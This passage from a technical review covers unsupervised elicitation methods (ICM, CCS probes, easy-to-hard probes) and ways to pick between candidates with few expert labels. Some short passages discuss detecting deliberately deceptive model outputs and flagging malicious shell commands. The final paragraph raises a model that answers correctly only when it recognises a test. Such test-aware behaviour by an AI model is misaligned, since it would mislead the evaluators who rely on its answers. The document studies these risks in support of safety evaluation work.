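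Even random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the prompting gap, presumably because the examples made the task and the answer format clear. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within a point of true labels. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61% accuracy and true labels at 68%, so label quality did matter there.

Part of the original gap came from a formatting error: the ICM prompts ended with a space. Llama tokens usually include the space before a word, so a separate space before a word is rare in the models' input. Given "The capital of France is " with the trailing space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy without examples, and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples more. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% without examples and 78% with true labels, compared with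 about 65% without examples in the original experiment. Even without examples, the model can therefore be more accurate than the annotators, and a better method could gain only about three points on this task.

The TruthfulQA result also isn't fully label-free, because the contradiction rule forced answers to the same question to have the same label if their *true* labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. Four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are wrong, so the rule required the model to label them all True or all False. A model that recognized one as wrong would label the other three correctly too.

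Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. A user without labels wouldn't know when to stop. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had more success. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, they report that ICM labels matched human judgments of everyday behaviour at least 81% of the time with each of four open models. ICM was weakest at comparing how pleasant two outcomes are, where Llama 8B reached only 60%.

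ICM also takes a lot of compute, because each step runs the model once for every item labelled so far. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 runs, and doubling the number of items quadruples the total. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, this took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

The simple methods fell behind when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on true labels then gave around ten points more accuracy. Fine-tuning on the model's own labels mostly gave no improvement, and accuracy sometimes fell to 50–55%. The researchers suggest that a large set of true labels teaches the model something new, whereas its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size, so methods that use the model's own labels have only been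 shown to match a small number of true labels.

### Mistakes that fit together

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to reach knowledge that people lack. A base model learns from human writing, so it can predict both what people would say and what is true. If people make consistent mistakes about a subject, labels that follow human opinion may be as easy to predict from one another as the true labels, and may also be consistent with each other. They may even score higher, because people usually write "true" next to what they believe. TruthfulQA is a poor test of this danger because people have already corrected its misconceptions in writing.

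A small experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows how much the consistency of mistakes can matter. Its models were trained on data that were half correct and half false. When the false half followed ten different rules, the models preferred the correct completion to a false one 90% of the time. When it followed a single rule, they did so only 47% of the time. Adding false rules split the false completions' share of probability among more alternatives, without raising the total probability of the correct ones. A majority vote is reliable for a similar reason when the wrong answers are scattered.

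Qiu, Ismail and colleagues are more optimistic in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026). They argue that a pretrained model's knowledge makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, and that better reasoning should expose inconsistencies that are hard to see. They also prove that, under certain conditions, measuring coherence with a model that closely matches the source of the data gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. But "accuracy" in that proof means matching the answers this source would give, so if the source is human writing, repeating its mistakes counts as accurate. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge is enough to single out the right set of beliefs.

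All the results with simple methods also come from favourable datasets, where the labels are roughly balanced and no feature is more salient than the truth. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped prompting did much worse without these advantages.

### Whether the score can rank candidates

ICM searches for labels, but we could also use its score to compare candidates. We would run every candidate on the same items, use one base model to score each set of answers, and pick the candidate with the highest score.

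The contradictions are the more reliable part of such a comparison because they set an upper limit on accuracy, just as disagreement between two candidates does. If a prompt judges 100 pairs of replies in both orders and contradicts itself on 12 pairs, it has made at least 12 errors in 200 judgments, so it is at most 94% accurate.

The evidence on mutual predictability is mixed. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had models predict how most people in 13 countries had answered survey questions. They compared ICM labels with randomly altered labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. When used as worked examples, the ICM labels led to better predictions on new questions, by about eight points according to the paper's text and five according to its detailed results. This is a good reason to prefer coherent examples in a prompt. But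 because the two sets of labels were equally accurate, the comparison can't show whether more coherent labels tend to be more accurate.

In a more relevant experiment, they added four true labels for each of the three countries with the worst results, held them fixed and ran ICM again. Coherence fell in all three, while accuracy on new questions rose, by more than 30 points for Nigeria. Ranking by coherence would have picked the worse labels every time. They also compared three ways of choosing which questions to label. Within each country, the more coherent run did better on new questions in seven of the eight comparisons without a tie, but its labels were more accurate in only six of nine, which is hardly better than guessing. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

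Qiu and colleagues tested coherence on two prompts for GPT-5. One asked for honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and the other asked for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored each group:

$$\text{score} = \ln p(\text{all solutions together}) - \sum_i \ln p(\text{solution } i \text{ alone}).$$

The honest solutions had higher scores, although the small model gave the deceptive ones higher probability when it read them one at a time. This result is encouraging for detecting a candidate that deliberately deceives, but two ordinary prompts differ far less. The comparison also doesn't show that coherence works better than a normal judge, because the small model never judged whether a solution was right. Qiu and colleagues caution that deception might look different if it arose naturally or through training.

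They also saw that a search can fail when it pushes coherence too far. When a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly rewrote its answers to school mathematics problems using its other answers as examples, some runs collapsed, which they attribute to answers that were coherent but inaccurate. Drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt made collapse less common.

When one answer is rare, a bad set of labels can score higher than the correct one, even without a search. Suppose 5 of 100 sequences of shell commands are malicious. In one candidate set, every label is "safe", and the base model predicts each label with a probability of 0.99, for a total log probability of −1.0. In another, every label is correct. If the base model gives the 95 "safe" labels a probability of 0.97 and the 5 "malicious" labels 0.6, the total is −5.4. The first set ranks higher even though it misses every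 malicious sequence, and the contradiction rule doesn't help, because no two of these sequences have to get different labels.

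## Testing the choice on stand-in tasks and a few checked answers

If the labels with the best coherence score miss every malicious sequence, the score doesn't reveal the error. We can look for such failures by trying the selection rule beforehand on tasks whose answers we know, or by having an expert check a few answers on the target task. The first method works only if the stand-in tasks share the real task's difficulties, and the usual benchmarks mostly don't. The second can require little checking, since about 35 well-chosen answers can show which of two candidates is better as reliably as 1,100 answers from separate random samples.

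### Rehearsing a selection rule

A rehearsal has four steps:

1. Collect several tasks with known answers that resemble the target task in format, in the number of possible answers and in how rare each answer is.
2. Hide the answers and run the whole procedure, including small decisions such as which layer to probe and when to stop a search.
3. Write down the candidate that the rule picks. Then bring out the answers and compare it with the average candidate and the oracle choice.
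4. Repeat this on altered versions of the tasks, for example with most of the malicious examples removed or a misleading hint in every prompt.

Each task is only one test of the rule, however many questions it contains. A rule that picks at random will beat the median candidate on at least four of five tasks about 19% of the time, so good results on five tasks are only weak evidence that a rule works, though poor results can still reveal a bad one. The worst result matters more than the average, because the user has only one target task.

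Standard benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are. These benchmarks usually have no feature more salient than the truth and about equal numbers of true and false answers. Canavan and colleagues point out that every question also has a definite answer that the model has some chance of knowing. A real task that people can't label may have none of these properties.

### Stress tests with the advantages removed

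Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which judged every claim at once, without reasoning first. These are the methods they compared:

| Kind of method | Versions | Labels used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | no examples, examples with random labels, bootstrapped examples | none |
| Label-free probes | random direction, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), first principal component | none |
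| Easy-to-hard probe | fitted to statements about which of two numbers is larger | easy task |
| Combinations | CCS plus easy labels, ensembles of many probes | none or easy task |
| Ceilings | prompt or probe given the true answers | target task |

In the first test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to each school mathematics problem. The researchers then added a distraction that favoured one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. It fell by less than 5 points for most methods when the distraction was extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three features to the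 model.

Naturally occurring distractions were harder to overcome. One dataset contained political statements from a fact-checking website, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of principal components still matched the labels for political leaning better than those for factual correctness. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

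Part of this test needs no labels. A user can apply a candidate to two different questions about the same items, such as whether each statement is correct and whether it is left-wing. If the two sets of answers are nearly identical, or nearly opposite, the candidate's answers probably don't depend on the question. The user still has to guess which other feature they might depend on.

### Rare answers and questions without answers

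The second property is balance. Subtracting the average activations also weakens the effect of truth when one answer is rare, and should remove that effect completely if every claim in the training set is false.

On mathematics, CCS and the first principal component did at least as well when the training set contained only wrong solutions as when it was balanced. They did significantly worse when it contained only right solutions. The 8B model can't recognize every wrong solution without working through the problem, so its activations may have varied even when the true labels did not. That could explain the result with only wrong solutions, but not the drop with only right ones.

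Results were worse on the shell commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini, that either did a routine task or tried to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method or combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe fitted to number comparisons, which did not use the training set. That probe reached 0.87 on the 70B model but 0.67 on the 8B model, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced training data.

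Scores were already low on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that followed length would learn nothing about malice. Other scores could be too high, because 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones included a command from a weaker model. A probe could therefore identify some safe sequences by recognizing which model wrote the commands.

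For the third test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured this by relative confidence:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\text{mathematics scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{equal mixture of both kinds of score})}.$$

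Relative confidence is 50% if the mathematics and political scores have the same average and spread, and it approaches 100% if every political claim gets the same middling score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. The bootstrapped prompt classified all politically liberal claims as correct, and some probes had learned to separate mathematics from politics. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture of claims is unrealistic and makes that mistake easier. Still, anyone who planned to trust only confident answers would have accepted many answers to questions that have no right answer.

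### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that easy labels and label-free searches would make up for each other's weaknesses. A search on the target questions finds features that vary across those questions, and easy labels can rule out the ones unrelated to truth. One version fits a probe by minimizing a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target questions and the error on the number comparisons.

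Another version adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, whose directions are either random or principal components. The probes can be weighted by their AUROC on the easy task. If $r_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, its weight is proportional to $e^{(r_i-0.5)/0.1}$, so a probe at 0.9 has about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. The other weighting method uses no labels. Each probe gets a positive weight if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the questions, and a negative weight otherwise.

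The gains were unreliable. The ensembles of principal components tracked factual correctness on the political statements but did not solve the same problem on the news comments. On the shell commands, when there were few or no malicious training examples, the easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model did better alone than any combination. Cluster normalization had reduced the influence of a stated opinion in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, but it made no appreciable difference to the influence of the professor's hint.

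### Labels inside "unsupervised" results

Some published results depend on labels that a user with a new task wouldn't have. The labels often enter through a setting rather than through the main method:

| Decision | How labels entered |
|---|---|
| Which end of a probe means "true" | Burns and colleagues kept the more accurate sign, and Canavan and colleagues kept the one with the higher AUROC |
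| Which layer to probe | Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unaltered mathematics problems |
| Which claims must share a label | Wen and colleagues used the true labels on TruthfulQA |
| How many questions a judge compares | Xiang and colleagues compared accuracy for different numbers |
| Which prompt to keep at the end | Singhal and colleagues used a labelled validation set where the task had one |
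| Which tasks to include | Yang and colleagues left out tasks with very rare answers and tasks on which every prompt did worse than guessing |

Choosing a setting this way can inflate a result even if the setting makes no difference. Suppose probes on 32 layers are each 60% accurate and make independent errors on 200 test questions. The best will score about 67% on average, by luck. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but real differences between layers add to it. Labels from a source task don't always solve the problem either. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the early layers that failed on negated statements looked almost perfect on the source task.

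Image recognition has the same problem. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) point out that methods for adapting classifiers to new data without labels rely heavily on labelled validation sets to choose between versions. In a rehearsal, researchers therefore have to make all of these decisions before anyone looks at the answers.

### How far easy labels carry over

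The easy-to-hard probe was the best method on one stress test but performed poorly on a smaller model. Other evidence on easy-to-hard generalization is also mixed.

The most encouraging results are from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave models easy questions with answers, as examples in a prompt or as training data, and tested them on hard questions. They then measured how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy ones provided:

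$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy labels} - \text{no labels}}{\text{hard labels} - \text{no labels}},$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. Easy labels usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The benefit shrank as the questions became easier: examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and examples from third grade 57%.

Some of this gain could come from showing the model the answer format, since Shrivastava and colleagues later found that even randomly labelled examples recover much of a similar gap. Hase and colleagues also tried trivial examples in the right format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were, so format can't explain all of the gain.

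Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion: training on easy questions helped mainly on questions of similar difficulty. They used results from thousands of models to estimate how hard each question was for models, divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, the fine-tuned model was sometimes less accurate than the original.

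How difficulty is defined may explain much of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found almost no relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, so a set of questions that people find easy probably includes some that models find hard. This helps users, who will label the questions people can answer. They also left out the results of training and testing on the same level, so where training hardly helped at any level, as on one set of science questions, we can't tell whether the cause was the difference in difficulty or whether fine-tuning didn't help at all.

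*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a study of training one model on feedback from another, reports much less sensitivity to difficulty. Training on grade-school problems and on very hard ones led to final scores within two points of each other. But a teacher model supplied the feedback in both cases, so this isn't evidence that easy human labels would do as well.

For probes, the type of question seems to matter at least as much as its difficulty. Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes fitted to MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also reports good transfer between several sets of factual questions, though not to specialized subjects. But when Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to one unusual kind of lie, its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, so reversing its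 answers would have given better results.

None of these studies used questions that people truly can't answer, because the researchers needed the answers to measure accuracy. Hase and colleagues say their results may not hold in some cases, such as unsolved scientific questions.

### How many answers to check

If an expert can answer even a few target questions, we can compare candidates directly. Suppose that candidate A is 80% accurate and candidate B 75%, and we want enough questions for this gap to equal two standard errors. If we test each candidate on its own random sample, the number of questions per candidate is

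$$n = \frac{4\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} = 556.$$

It is more efficient to give both candidates the same questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions, the number falls to

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.15 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} = 236.$$

On a yes/no task, as explained earlier, the expert needs to check only the disagreements:

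| Design | Questions per candidate | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 556 | 1,112 |
| Shared questions | 236 | 236 |
| Shared questions, disagreements only | 236 | about 35 |

With about 240 questions, we would expect 36 disagreements, with A right on 24 and B on 12. Two equally good candidates would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. If A really is better by this much, a sample of this size has only an even chance of showing a gap of at least two standard errors. Doubling the sample to about 480 questions raises that chance to about 80% and requires only about 70 checked answers.

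Smaller gaps in accuracy take more questions and more checked answers to detect. To tell a candidate that is 80% accurate from one that is 78% accurate when they disagree on 10% of questions, we need about 1,000 shared questions and 100 checked answers. If there are more than two possible answers, we also have to check some disagreements where both candidates turn out to be wrong.

Checking only the disagreements doesn't show how accurate either candidate is, so the expert can also check a random sample of the questions on which the candidates agree. If all 50 answers in a sample are right, the error rate on the agreed questions is probably below 6%.

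### Choosing which questions to check

With twenty candidates there are 190 pairs, and some questions distinguish many pairs at once. Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, looks for these questions. It works as follows:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions into a consensus answer for each question, and use it to make a first estimate of each candidate's confusion matrix.
2. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
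3. For every unlabelled question, estimate how much knowing the answer would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
4. Ask the expert about the most informative question, update the confusion matrices, and return to the second step.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text classification tasks with over 3,500 models. More than half of the time, it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. It beat five other methods on 18 of the tasks. But on a grammar task where one answer was more common, it overestimated how evenly balanced the answers were and came to favour a model that gave the same answer to everything. Its total loss over the first 100 labels was six times that of random sampling. The candidates were also trained classifiers rather than prompts, and elaborate ways of choosing what to label had little advantage in the *AgentSSL*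 experiments. Labelling randomly chosen disagreements is safer when one answer is rare or there are few candidates.

Disagreement is harder to define for free text. One baseline in *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) calculates how much each model's answer differs from the others on average, and collects a label only if these averages vary between models. This wouldn't work for two candidates, because their averages would always be equal under any symmetric measure of difference.

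### Adding a judge's verdicts to the labels

A model judge can score answers to thousands of questions that no expert has time to check. Its scores may be biased, but a small random sample of expert labels can be used to correct for this. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts it to comparing two systems.

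Suppose a judge scores candidate A 8 points higher than B on 10,000 unlabelled questions. On 200 labelled questions, the judge puts A ahead by 9 points but the expert by only 4, so the judge exaggerates A's lead by 5. The corrected estimate is 8 − 5 = 3 points. In general,

$$\text{estimated gap} = \lambda\,\overline{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \overline{E}_{\text{labelled}} - \lambda\,\overline{J}_{\text{labelled}},$$

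where $\overline{J}$ is the judge's average score difference, $\overline{E}$ is the expert's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. The example uses $\lambda = 1$, and a value of zero ignores the judge. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

Gao and colleagues show that, when unlabelled questions far outnumber labelled ones, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's and the expert's score differences. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only about 25% of the labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If both outcomes are equally common and errors are equally likely in either direction, the correlation is 0.37 and the saving is about 13%.

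Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the model under test is at least as accurate as the judge, no correction for the judge's errors can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model and a judge are both 80% accurate on yes/no questions and make independent errors, the reduction is about 26%. In their experiments, the reductions were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

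A judge can still reduce the number of disagreements that need labels. Suppose A is right on two thirds of its disagreements with B, and the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time. The squared correlation between the judge's picks and the right answers is one third, so about 24 labels would give as precise an estimate as 35 without the judge, if there were many more disagreements for the judge to score. The labels have to be a random sample of the disagreements. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining labels with a judge's scores in this way assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier answers, which rules out simply reusing the labels that CODA picks. Newer versions allow sampling that depends on earlier answers.

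Another approach is to model the judge's errors. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and accepts 76% of all answers, then the candidate's accuracy $a$ satisfies $0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.76$, so $a$ is 80%. If the judge really accepts 30% of wrong answers, the accuracy is 77%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimates and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

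### Learning from all the candidates' scores

Semi-supervised model evaluation uses the candidates in place of a judge. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as a point whose coordinates are all the candidates' scores. Questions with different true answers tend to form different clusters. The unlabelled questions show the shapes of the clusters, and a few labelled ones help identify which answer each cluster represents.

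The fitted clouds give a probability for each possible answer to every unlabelled question. If the probability of yes is 90%, a candidate that answers yes scores 0.9 and one that answers no scores 0.1. Averaging these scores over all the questions estimates each candidate's accuracy. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, this method doesn't assume that the candidates make independent errors.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled questions, the estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average, compared with 3.4 points for the next best method. Across several measures of performance, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone, though this advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. For classifiers built from language models, the error was only 2.3 times smaller.

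Even an error of 1.5 points can be too large to choose between two similar prompts. The method also needs scores rather than just answers, and it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled questions come from the same source. A small labelled sample can also miss rare answers. If 5% of command sequences are malicious, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. The user would then have no labelled example from the malicious cloud, which matters most, and might mistake a cloud of unusually long sequences for it.

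### When no answer can be checked

A label-free method can fail without anyone noticing. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law. If the method reports no violations, either the systems are obeying the law or the method can't recognize violations, and good results on ordinary benchmarks don't show which.

The user can still plant cases. For example, a security team can write 100 malicious command sequences, hide them among the real ones, and count how many each candidate flags. Missing 40 is a strong reason to reject a candidate. Finding all 100 is weaker evidence in its favour, because real attackers may use methods the team didn't think of. The team also has to count how many real sequences each candidate flags, since a candidate that flags everything will find every planted case.

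Planted cases can also test for a suspected distraction, as reversing Alice's opinion did in the film-review prompts. The team can write long and short versions of the same attack and see whether the verdict changes. All these tests assume the model treats planted and real cases alike. A model that deliberately interferes with elicitation might answer correctly only when it recognizes a test, and Canavan and colleagues did not test such models.
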